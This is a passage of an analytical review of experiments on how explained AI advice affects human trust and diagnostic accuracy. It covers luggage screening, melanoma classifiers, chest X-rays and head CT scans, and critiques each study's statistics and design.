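Airport security staff also search cluttered images for objects that are hard to see. Drzakowski had 253 undergraduates look for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage and let them use an automatic screener. She distinguished the decision to use the screener from the decision to monitor it for errors. Trust and feelings towards the screener influenced both. The distinction matters for explanations because two users can accept every answer even if only one of them checks it first.

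In another baggage experiment, *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs automated* (2015), participants received advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They under-used both, whereas the students at Fort Sill mostly erred by following wrong advice. One possible reason is that participants had to reject one adviser whenever the two disagreed. Among participants who did rely on advice, those who liked the automation more than the person increasingly relied on the automation during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance.

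A classifier can also flag individual images as uncertain, to provide the image-specific information that a general explanation lacks. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested such flags with 196 online participants, who imagined running a company and choosing between classifiers of handwritten digits. All participants compared two classifiers by their accuracy figures, and 100 also saw the output of Unsupervised DeepView, a method that maps a whole dataset, colours the regions where the classifier is certain or uncertain, and shows example digits from each.

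The two classifiers on these maps had the same accuracy. One marked badly written digits as uncertain, which makes sense, while the other marked well-written ones. This is a good comparison because accuracy can't explain a difference in trust, so participants have to judge whether the marks are sensible. But one classifier also had far fewer uncertain images, and participants might prefer the map that shows less uncertainty.

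The experiment also measures how people rate whole classifiers, not how they use the marks. A participant could correctly prefer the sensible classifier and still accept its answer on a digit it had marked as uncertain. To test that, researchers would have to let people classify digits with the classifier's help and count how often they caught its errors.

The marks are also hard to interpret because they have two possible meanings. Unsupervised DeepView calls an image uncertain if the classifier is unsure, or if someone could easily have manipulated the image to fool the classifier. A second look may help if the classifier is unsure, but it may not reveal manipulation, because attackers try to make their changes hard to notice.

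### From a simple rule to a deep network

A user's first impression of an aid, and her reaction when it errs, depend on what she sees it do and what people tell her about it, but not obviously on what happens inside it, so the pattern at Fort Sill could recur with deep networks. In the HIVE experiment on bird photographs, explanations similarly inclined people to believe wrong predictions. The size of the effect may differ among professionals. Lee and See report that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did, so radiologists who have used image-reading software for years may not behave like undergraduates. Real searches also differ from experiments in how often a target appears, and when targets are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms.

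Explaining the errors themselves is much harder with a deep network. If a detector flags every patch shaped like a person, its developers can state the rule, and a user can work out that tree stumps and shadows will cause errors. A network's developers may not know what it responds to. For example, the developers of a COVID-19 classifier could reasonably have warned radiologists that it might confuse the disease with other kinds of pneumonia, but this warning would have left out the side markers that DeGrave and colleagues later found such classifiers using. A radiologist who followed it would have double-checked the difficult cases and trusted the classifier on easy ones, where a marker could mislead it just as badly.

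However, a network can give a confidence score for each image, unlike a general warning, which is the same for every image. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, such scores gave some warning of false alarms. A user could reasonably adjust her trust according to the score if someone has checked the scores against diagnoses at her own hospital.

Experience with a network can also mislead when conditions change. A radiologist may learn over several years how far to trust a classifier, then move to a hospital where the same classifier misses almost every case of a certain disease, as one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks did for fluid in the lung tissue. False alarms might make her suspicious, but a missed case produces no alarm, so she may assume the patient is healthy.

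## Skin lesions judged by dermatologists, family doctors and the public

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, but studies of skin lesions allow a comparison with doctors. Dermatologists, family doctors and lay people with a phone camera all have reason to ask whether a mole is dangerous, and researchers have tested the effect of advice with explanations on each group.

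### A classifier that names the signs of melanoma

Dermatologists examine suspicious moles under magnification and look for known signs of melanoma, such as streaks at the edge. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a classifier that reports such signs along with its diagnosis (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2023). They wanted to answer Rudin's objection that users have to guess why a heat map highlights an area.

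Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and moles, choosing from a fixed list the characteristics that explained each diagnosis. The classifier learned to detect each characteristic separately, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. The clinician sees the diagnosis, a sentence naming the characteristics, and outlines around the areas where the classifier detected them.

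This is a concept bottleneck whose second part is a simple count. The count is fixed, so it isn't trained to use small differences between concept scores, which leaves less room for leakage than in the bird model. The sentence therefore describes fairly faithfully how the diagnosis follows from the characteristics. It could still mislead if, for example, the detector for streaks responds to something else.

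Naming the characteristics didn't reduce accuracy. The classifier that named them had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary classifier. Its Grad-CAM maps were about 36 times as strong inside the lesion as outside, while the ordinary classifier's were 4 times as strong. This suggests that the classifier that named characteristics relied less on rulers and other surroundings.

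Chanda and colleagues also measured how closely the classifier's reasons matched those of clinicians. They doubled the number of shared characteristics and divided it by the sum of the numbers each side chose. If a clinician picks three, the classifier picks two and they have one in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between classifier and clinician and 0.28 between two clinicians. The team calls this strong alignment. The classifier matched clinicians about as closely as they matched each other, but clinicians evidently often give different reasons for judging the same lesion.

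### Why trust rose more than accuracy

The team tested the system with 116 clinicians in three phases. Each clinician diagnosed lesions first without help, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation.

| Phase | Balanced accuracy | Agreement with the classifier | Agreement when the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66.2% | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 72.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
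| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 79.5% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone clearly helped. Adding the explanation significantly increased the clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. A difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time even if explanations had no effect (P = 0.34).

The agreement figures may explain why accuracy hardly moved. If the classifier is right about 81 lesions in 100, clinicians shown only its diagnosis would follow correct advice on about 65 lesions and wrong advice on about 12. With explanations, they would follow correct advice on about 66.6 and wrong advice on about 12.9. They would gain 1.5 lesions by accepting more correct advice and lose 0.9 by accepting more wrong advice, a net gain of about half a lesion. This estimate is rough because it treats balanced accuracy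 as the share of correct diagnoses. The increase in agreement with wrong advice could be due to chance (P = 0.126), but nothing here suggests that the explanations helped clinicians catch the classifier's mistakes.

Clinicians' trust in the classifier rose more when its reasons overlapped with their own. People may judge colleagues in much the same way, but shared reasons are evidence for a diagnosis only if they are more common when the diagnosis is right. This classifier learned its reasons from dermatologists, so it may wrongly identify suspicious structures in the same harmless moles that they do. A clinician would then become more confident in a wrong diagnosis because the classifier had made the same mistake.

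Clinicians with more experience of examining magnified lesions tended to gain more from the explanations, although the correlation was only 0.2. Those who rarely did such examinations had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone and the largest drop when explanations were added. Perhaps they couldn't check whether a named characteristic was present, and the extra information distracted them.

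### A second look at the same lesions

The group's next study did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. The dermatologists judged the images first with the classifier's diagnosis alone, then again with explanations.

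| Group | Balanced accuracy, diagnosis only | With explanation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam (51 dermatologists) | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated device (25) | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |
| All 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |

The device group's gain of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance. But with only 25 people, the test was unlikely to detect an effect of this size, and the gain isn't far from the webcam group's 3.2 points.

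The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Judging from the P values, the first is compatible with a true effect of about −1 to +3 points and the second with one of about 0.5 to 5 points, so a real gain of one or two points would fit both.

The explanations may not have caused the gain. A dermatologist looking at a mole a second time may notice something she missed, whatever appears beside it. If half of the 16 images were melanomas, each image counts for 6.25 points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist, which a second look could plausibly produce. The first study also put explanations last, so its smaller gain may be inflated too. The team could have separated the two effects by showing some dermatologists the plain diagnosis twice, or by giving half of them the explanations first.

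The classifier's quality may also have mattered. If explanations mainly lead people to agree with a classifier, they will raise accuracy more when the classifier is better. In the device group, dermatologists agreed with the classifier on 342 of 400 judgements before they saw explanations and 355 afterwards. Their accuracy rose by 2.3 points, or about 9 judgements, so they must have followed right advice roughly 11 more times and wrong advice 2 more times. The gain looks more like extra agreement with an accurate classifier than better detection of its errors, although the numbers are small.

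For this study, the team added an output layer to the classifier and trained it on images with and without the dermatologists' annotations. Balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from the team's own collection and 76.9% on images from elsewhere, where an ordinary network reached 77.1%. But if the new layer determines the diagnosis, a simple count of the named characteristics no longer does, and the sentence explaining the diagnosis may be less faithful than before.

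Eye tracking recorded how often a dermatologist's gaze paused on the screen. On images where dermatologists agreed with the classifier, they paused 14.2 times on average with the diagnosis alone and 16.7 times with an explanation. Where they disagreed, the figures were 19.6 and 22.7. Chanda and colleagues interpret more pauses as greater mental effort. Difficult lesions probably cause both the disagreement and the extra pauses that come with it. The increase with explanations is harder to interpret, because an explanation adds text and outlines to the screen, and a dermatologist can look at these without checking them against the lesion.

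Dermatologists with more experience paused less often, but they gained no more or less from the explanations than others. The weak advantage for experienced clinicians in the first study may have been due to chance, or it may appear only when a study includes people who rarely examine lesions this way.

### Written explanations for the public

Lay people lack the knowledge to check a named characteristic, and many now get their explanations from language models. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with other kinds in two experiments, one with the public and one with family doctors. The work appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

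In the first experiment, 623 lay participants took a short tutorial on a checklist for melanoma that begins with asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. They then judged 12 photographs, each once with a classifier's advice and once without. The advice was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. It always included a diagnosis and a confidence figure, and three of the four groups also got an explanation. One group saw a Grad-CAM heat map, one saw similar images with the same label, and one read a few lines written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

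The table shows how much the advice changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Form of advice | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Some press accounts, including DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), give these changes as plain percentages, but the arithmetic confirms that they are percentage points. With ten right and two wrong pieces of advice, the written explanations should change accuracy by (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12, which is 7.65 and matches the overall figure. For a participant who starts at 70% accuracy, a loss of 21.1 percentage points leaves 48.9%, whereas a loss of 21.1% leaves 55.2%.

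Forms of advice that helped more when the classifier was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people follow advice more often without helping them judge it. The evidence for this pattern is stronger than for any single figure. Compared with the plain diagnosis, the written explanation made no significant difference on right advice alone or wrong advice alone, but it significantly widened the gap between the two (P = 0.032).

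Even so, as with the soldier detector, persuasive explanations can improve overall accuracy if the classifier is good. Compared with the plain diagnosis, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people always reacted this way, written explanations would raise overall accuracy with any classifier that is right more than about 58% of the time. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, making a similar point about the advice in general. She explains that wrong advice hurt users more than right advice helped them, but that they improved overall because the classifier was very good.

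Advice mainly reduced false alarms and hardly helped participants find more cancers. Across all four forms, advice raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain that could easily be chance.

The written explanations were also of limited use for understanding the classifier, because GPT-4V wrote them without access to the classifier's workings. It received the photograph, the classifier's label and an instruction to explain the diagnosis using the checklist, so it could only write a justification that fitted the image. For one harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had labelled as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half didn't match the other. Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. Participants had just learned the same checklist, which may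 have made such text especially convincing.

They also seemed unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations still raised accuracy about 9 points more than similar images did, and over 11 points more than heat maps did. When the classifier was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

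These results may not apply to every kind of written explanation. GPT-4V had to justify another model's answer, while the language model in the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* explained its own. The participants took part in 2024, and much more capable language models have appeared since. A better model might describe a lesion more accurately, but if it still has to justify whatever label it receives, it might also make a wrong label more convincing.

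### Did family doctors resist wrong advice?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and the conditions ranged from eczema to a rare skin lymphoma. The classifier's advice was right about 79% of the time, but only because the team had selected the images to achieve that rate. Its balanced accuracy on the experiment's four main diseases was 47.8%.

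Without advice, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form one.

That account is reasonable, but this experiment is a weak test of it. Lay participants were right about 70% of the time without advice, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a lot, while the doctors averaged 11.5% and had little accuracy to lose. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to the classifier's wrong diagnosis would not change a doctor's score. To measure resistance to wrong advice directly, the team would need to count how often doctors adopted the wrong label.

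The doctors also often failed to follow good advice. If they had always entered the classifier's answer first, their first diagnosis would have been right about 80% of the time on the main diseases, but it was right only 33% of the time. The right answer was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so they often listed it below another one. They may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to put any advice first.

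A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task, is more informative because it holds the difficulty constant. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the classifier was right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. Expertise therefore seems to help, but not hugely.

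Even this comparison has a problem, because the definition of deference partly measures skill. In the lay experiment, the classifier was wrong on only two images, and anyone who got both wrong counted as deferential. Someone who ignored the advice and was right 70% of the time would have a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of getting both wrong. For someone who was right half the time, the chance would be 25%. Weaker participants are thus more likely to count as deferential even if they never defer. This could explain some of the difference between students and doctors. It also weakens another of the team's findings, that deferential lay participants had been less accurate without advice (65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

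Doctors, unlike the public, gained most from the plain diagnosis (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7). Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation, which is true of the averages, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and could be due to chance differences between the doctors in each group.

Written explanations may also have helped doctors recognize when they were likely to be wrong. The correlation between a doctor's confidence and her accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without advice. A family doctor who knows when she is probably wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which may be more useful than a slightly more accurate first diagnosis.

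The team also varied whether people saw the advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Final accuracy was about the same either way, but among doctors given written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the advice came first. The team therefore recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's. The recommendation is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak. The 153 doctors were split among eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points corresponds to roughly four doctors. The increase among the public averaged 8.4 points and wasn't significant.

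Xu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research in other medical fields found that wrong advice misled experts too. A stricter test would be to study doctors who read chest X-rays with advice and explanations, provided they perform well enough alone that their accuracy could fall.

### Warning lay users about a classifier's limits

Because the public is easily persuaded, Xu and colleagues suggest that tools for lay people should show how uncertain and fallible the classifier is in each case. Ventura and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a representative sample of 418 UK adults. Participants saw each lesion with its melanoma score, a heat map made with integrated gradients, and a reliability score from 0 to 100. The reliability score measures how similar the image is to the classifier's training data. One lesion had a melanoma score of 98 but a reliability score of 11, so the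 classifier made a confident prediction about an image unlike most of its training images.

Before they began, participants received one of five introductions. The first had no example predictions, the second had examples in which the classifier was confident, the third had examples in which it was unconfident, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth added a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the classifier's result.

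Participants then viewed 15 cases. For each one, they rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it seemed, and estimated its quality. They earned a bonus for estimating quality accurately, so they had no financial reason to report high or low trust. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between these ratings and benchmarks of how well the classifier performed.

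Only the warning about altered photographs reliably affected the calibration of the case-by-case ratings. Showing people unconfident predictions did not, even though these also reveal a weakness. Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either, which isn't very surprising because participants never learned the true diagnoses. The students at Fort Sill, by contrast, could see an aid make errors and lose trust in it.

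The cases people happened to see explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues had divided the cases into five sets, and the classifier performed better on some than on others. One possible explanation is that people trust a classifier more when its predictions look sensible. But the set could also make a large difference to calibration even if nobody reacted to the cases. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, and the classifier was right on 60% of one set and 80% of another, the first group's trust would be 10 points too high and the second group's 10 points too low.

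The benchmarks also can't show whether people trusted the right predictions more than the wrong ones, because they describe the classifier's performance on a set of cases or overall. If the classifier is right on 12 of 15 cases, a participant who rates every prediction at 80 matches its accuracy, but her ratings don't distinguish the three wrong predictions from the right ones. In Lee and See's terms, she is well calibrated but has no resolution. Participants also struggled to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so the three ratings may all have measured a general impression of each prediction.

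Most importantly, participants judged the predictions but never decided what to do about a lesion. In real life, a person with a worrying mole has to decide whether to see a doctor. A warning that makes her doubt a low melanoma score may lead her to book an appointment she would otherwise have skipped, but if it makes her doubt a high score, she may stay at home with a melanoma. A general warning applies equally to both scores, so an experiment that averages trust over all cases could miss the harm.

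One practical advantage of the warning about altered photographs is that a user can act on it without medical knowledge. She can photograph the mole again from another angle or in better light, and if the score changes a lot, she has good reason not to rely on it. Participants in this study couldn't try that, because the images and results they saw were fixed.

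## Chest X-rays and head scans read with explained advice

Family doctors were so inaccurate at diagnosing rare skin diseases that wrong advice could hardly lower their scores. Many doctors read chest X-rays fairly well without help, so it is easier to see whether bad advice misleads them. Researchers have given them advice explained by anything from a simple arrow to a written justification, and have run a similar experiment on head scans.

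### Arrows on advice that was always right

Commercial X-ray software often marks suspicious areas with arrows. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested such arrows on 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. For half of the cases, arrows pointed to the area on which the diagnosis was based. A senior radiologist on the research team prepared all of the advice, but some participants believed that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

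All the advice was correct. The table shows how much the arrows and the AI label raised accuracy, in percentage points, on the six X-rays in the analysis. (The team left out one X-ray that showed no disease and another whose arrows were missing because of a technical fault.)

| Group | Gain from arrows | Gain from AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 3.4 (P = 0.120) | 3.2 (P = 0.155) |
| Other physicians | 5.7 (P = 0.042) | 4.2 (P = 0.129) |

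These gains are hard to interpret because the team counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. Someone who agreed every time without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The score would rise whether the arrows helped physicians see the disease or only made the advice look more authoritative. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the AI label raised accuracy nearly as much as the arrows did, even though it contains no information about the X-ray. Both effects were significant in an analysis of the two groups together.

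In the same analysis, the arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when physicians thought a radiologist had written the advice, but by only about 1.3 when they thought it came from an AI. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.139), but the smaller figure is the relevant one for an AI product.

The evidence that non-radiologists benefit *more* is also weaker than the study's title might suggest. The arrows had a significant effect for non-radiologists and not for radiologists, but the two gains differ by only about two points, and the radiologists had less room to improve. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help radiologists too.

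Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because a single mistake among eight cases might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser altogether. In their earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice. Physicians agreed with correct, unmarked advice about equally often in both experiments, so the team thinks those in the second would also have accepted wrong advice. That seems likely, but the two experiments don't show whether an arrow would have made wrong advice more convincing or easier to catch.

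### What a reader can check

An arrow can help a physician find a faint nodule behind a rib that she had overlooked. It also lets her test the advice, because she can immediately examine the exact place where the nodule is supposed to be. If that place looks normal to her, she has a reason to reject the advice.

The test only works for someone who can read that part of the image. A physician who can't tell a small nodule from a blood vessel seen end-on will find an arrow equally convincing over either. Advice that the patient is healthy also leaves nothing to point at, so the normal X-ray in the arrow study had no arrow. A mark can therefore expose a false alarm but is much less likely to expose a disease that the classifier missed.

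The results of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* fit this account. Radiologists decided whether 50 chest X-rays showed at least one lung lesion. Those with unexplained AI advice averaged 79.1% balanced accuracy, and those with explained advice averaged 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If that rate is the sensitivity, specificity must have been about 68% with unexplained advice and 77% with explained advice.

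The radiologists found no more disease with explanations, but they raised fewer false alarms. This looks like better judgement, because if they had only become more reluctant to report lesions, they would also have missed more of them.

A heat map doesn't always provide something definite to check. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a heat map as well. The heat map came from SmoothGrad, which averages derivatives over many slightly noisy copies of the image. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map. The second gain was about 7 of 875 readings and wasn't statistically significant. Even this small gain may overstate the heat map's effect, because the heat map always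 came last, as the explanations did in the melanoma studies.

The other common way to explain a result in medical imaging is to show similar past cases with known diagnoses. These are harder to check than a mark on the image, because the reader has to decide whether the images are alike in the ways that matter. Two chest X-rays can look very similar because the patients have the same build. The selection of cases can also mislead her. If a program retrieves the five pneumonia cases most like her patient's X-ray, she learns that pneumonia can look like this, but not how often healthy lungs look the same.

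One advantage of similar cases is that they can show what a rare disease looks like. An arrow shows a physician where to look, but she may not recognise a disease she has never seen before. Among the lay participants who judged skin lesions, similar images helped slightly more than heat maps when the advice was right and hurt slightly more when it was wrong. But that comparison is weak evidence about radiologists, who can judge medical similarity much better.

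### Written explanations and wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with text explanations and included plenty of wrong advice. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained in reading chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. One set came with advice alone, and the others added a heat map, a text explanation or both.

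For every X-ray, the aid proposed one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. Three radiologists had established which proposals were correct, and the team selected cases so that 70% of the proposals were correct.

The participants thought they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the predictions. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps. A second part of the model generated short text explanations from the classifier's image features and predicted finding. It was trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so its explanations read much like a radiologist's. Like GPT-4V in the skin-lesion experiment, it generated a justification for a finding that was already fixed.

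Average accuracy across all the X-rays didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who had only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who had both explanations, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only the heat map. The text-only group also agreed with the aid more often overall, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

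The overall average doesn't show this because right advice was more than twice as common as wrong advice. In every 100 cases, a 7-point drop in accuracy on the 30 with wrong advice means about two fewer correct answers, and a gain of only 3 points on the 70 with right advice is enough to offset that.

On average, participants ranked the text-only system first, slightly ahead of the one with both explanations, and the heat-map system last, below the one with no explanation. They also thought the heat-map system was on average 17% less accurate than the text-only system, although both used the same classifier. A hospital that let its doctors choose might well end up with the text-only system, which made wrong advice hardest to reject.

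### Good explanations for bad advice

The radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Medical correctness differs from both faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation can be mostly correct even when the advice is wrong. For example, it might correctly describe a cloudy area at the base of the right lung but attribute it to pneumonia when part of the lung has collapsed.

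Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into good and poor at the median rating. Explanations were most useful when right advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. The table shows participants' expected accuracy in these cases, according to the team's statistical model. The team gives the figure for text, and the other figures are calculated from the differences it reports.

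| Explanation | Accuracy when quality matched the advice |
|---|---|
| Text only | 76.5% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Heat map only | 79.1% |
| Text and heat map | 83.6% |

Explanations tended to do harm when their quality didn't match the correctness of the advice. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points with both heat maps and text, although the second result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.06). Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a comparatively good text explanation than when it came with no explanation.

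Participants seem to have judged the advice partly by the quality of its explanation. This strategy is reasonable with this model, because its wrong advice generally came with less accurate explanations. But it could fail with a model that describes X-rays more accurately, because that model would probably write fewer poor explanations for its wrong advice too.

The experiment also can't show how often this strategy would succeed in a hospital. The team chose cases so that every level of explanation quality was well represented, so mismatches may have been more common than in normal use. Some differences were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and heat maps when explanation quality matched the advice remained significant.

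### Why a heat map made the text safer

Participants liked the text explanations and disliked the heat maps, but adding a heat map reduced their over-reliance on the text. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people over-rely on text because it sounds assertive or human, and that they can combine what they read with what they see to work out when the AI is wrong.

The combination may work because the heat map gives the reader something to compare the text with. Suppose the text reports "an opacity in the left lower lobe, consistent with pneumonia". A medical student given only the text has to check it against the X-ray, which she finds hard to read. With a heat map, she can also check whether the colour lies over the left lower lobe. If it lies over the shoulder, she has a reason to doubt the text, and noticing this takes very little skill. The comparison can catch some errors, but it doesn't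 establish that the text is true, since both explanations could point to the same harmless shadow.

The heat map may simply have lowered people's opinion of the system, so that they agreed with it less often. Some of the results are consistent with this. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants with both explanations were 5.7 points less accurate than those with only text, which means they rejected more correct advice.

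However, general scepticism can't explain the large gain in the table. Of the 80 X-rays, 56 had right advice and 24 had wrong advice, and about half of the explanations counted as good. Right advice with a good explanation must therefore have been more common than wrong advice with a poor one, by about 16 X-rays. In these cases, someone who agreed less often with all advice would lose more than she gained. But participants with both explanations did 7.1 points better than those with only text, so they must have been selective about which advice they rejected.

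Participants' ratings of individual explanations partly support the idea that they used heat maps as a check. When they correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated less accurate heat maps as more useful, as they might if a nonsensical map had alerted them to the error. But this pattern didn't appear for text alone or for text and heat maps combined. A more direct test would be to check whether participants rejected the advice more often when the text and heat map contradicted each other.

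### Why reading time doesn't reveal checking

Reading time may not be a reliable sign of how carefully doctors check the advice. In this experiment, participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They spent longer with text than with a heat map but still accepted more wrong advice. They may have spent the extra seconds just reading the text.

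With a heat map added to the text, participants took only 0.3 seconds longer, which wasn't a significant difference, and performed much better on wrong advice. This suggests that a useful check can be very quick. Participants also spent about as long on inaccurate explanations as on accurate ones, and took no longer to reject advice than to accept it.

A doctor may therefore agree with the advice within ten seconds either because the pneumonia is obvious or because she has stopped examining the X-rays herself. To tell which, a hospital would have to compare how often she agrees when the advice is right and when it is wrong, which requires knowing the true diagnoses.

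### Head scans and the cost of rejecting good advice

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, reached a different conclusion about which failure matters more. Their 125 participants, from ten countries, looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions, once without advice, once with a plain prediction and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The order was random, so participants didn't always see the annotated version last, when they already knew the scans.

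*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the study for clinicians, reports that the study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty participants were radiologists, and the other 75 were physicians from other fields or medical trainees. The advice was right for 80% of the scans and wrong for the rest.

Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain, and this reduced their performance more than following wrong advice did. Annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice, and improved performance most on difficult scans that showed bleeding. A mark should help most on these scans because it can lead someone to a faint bleed they would otherwise have missed.

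Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no advice (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). This would raise the accuracy of someone who is right 80% of the time unaided to 88%. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of being given the right answer from the benefit of seeing where the bleeding is. It also leaves out the ten scans with wrong advice, on which annotations might have done harm. Readings with correct annotated advice were on average 1.8 seconds shorter than unaided ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

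*Calibrating Reliance* supports the view that clinicians often reject good advice. More than 300 medical professionals made diagnoses in six settings, including knee MRI scans and endoscopy, and then received AI advice. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. They rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and rejecting good advice was also more consequential. The study's design may have contributed, since people who have already committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it.

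### How the balance depends on the aid

The head-scan result doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians trust AI too little. As with the soldier detector, the balance of errors depends on how often the aid is right, and here 40 scans came with correct advice and only 10 with wrong advice. Under-reliance therefore causes more errors whenever a reader rejects correct advice more than a quarter as often as she accepts wrong advice. For example, a reader who rejects 15% of correct advice and accepts 40% of wrong advice would still make more errors by rejecting correct advice (6) than by accepting wrong advice (4). The result is therefore compatible with clinicians who are quite easily misled. It may also conflict less with the results of Kayser and colleagues than it seems to, because their aid was wrong in 30% of cases, which gave over-reliance more chances to cause errors.

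If a doctor finds a bleed without advice and then changes her mind because the aid reports none, the aid has caused a new error. When she misses a bleed both on her own and after the aid flags it, the advice has only failed to prevent an error. Each kind of error counts as one wrong diagnosis, but this design could separate them because every participant also read each scan unaided.

In a hospital, the balance can even differ between the same aid's two answers. For example, an aid with 90% sensitivity and specificity might read 1,000 head scans, 50 of which show bleeding.

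| Aid's answer | Scans | Answer is right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| No bleeding | 860 | 855 | 99% |

The aid is right on 90% of all scans, but two thirds of its alarms are false. A doctor who accepts all its advice because of its overall accuracy will make 100 errors, most of them false alarms. If she instead distrusts the alarms and ignores them all, she will make only 50 errors but miss the 45 bleeds that the aid found. Patients would almost certainly be worse off, because an undetected bleed can kill, while a false alarm may only mean another look at the scan.

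### Conditions that the experiments leave out

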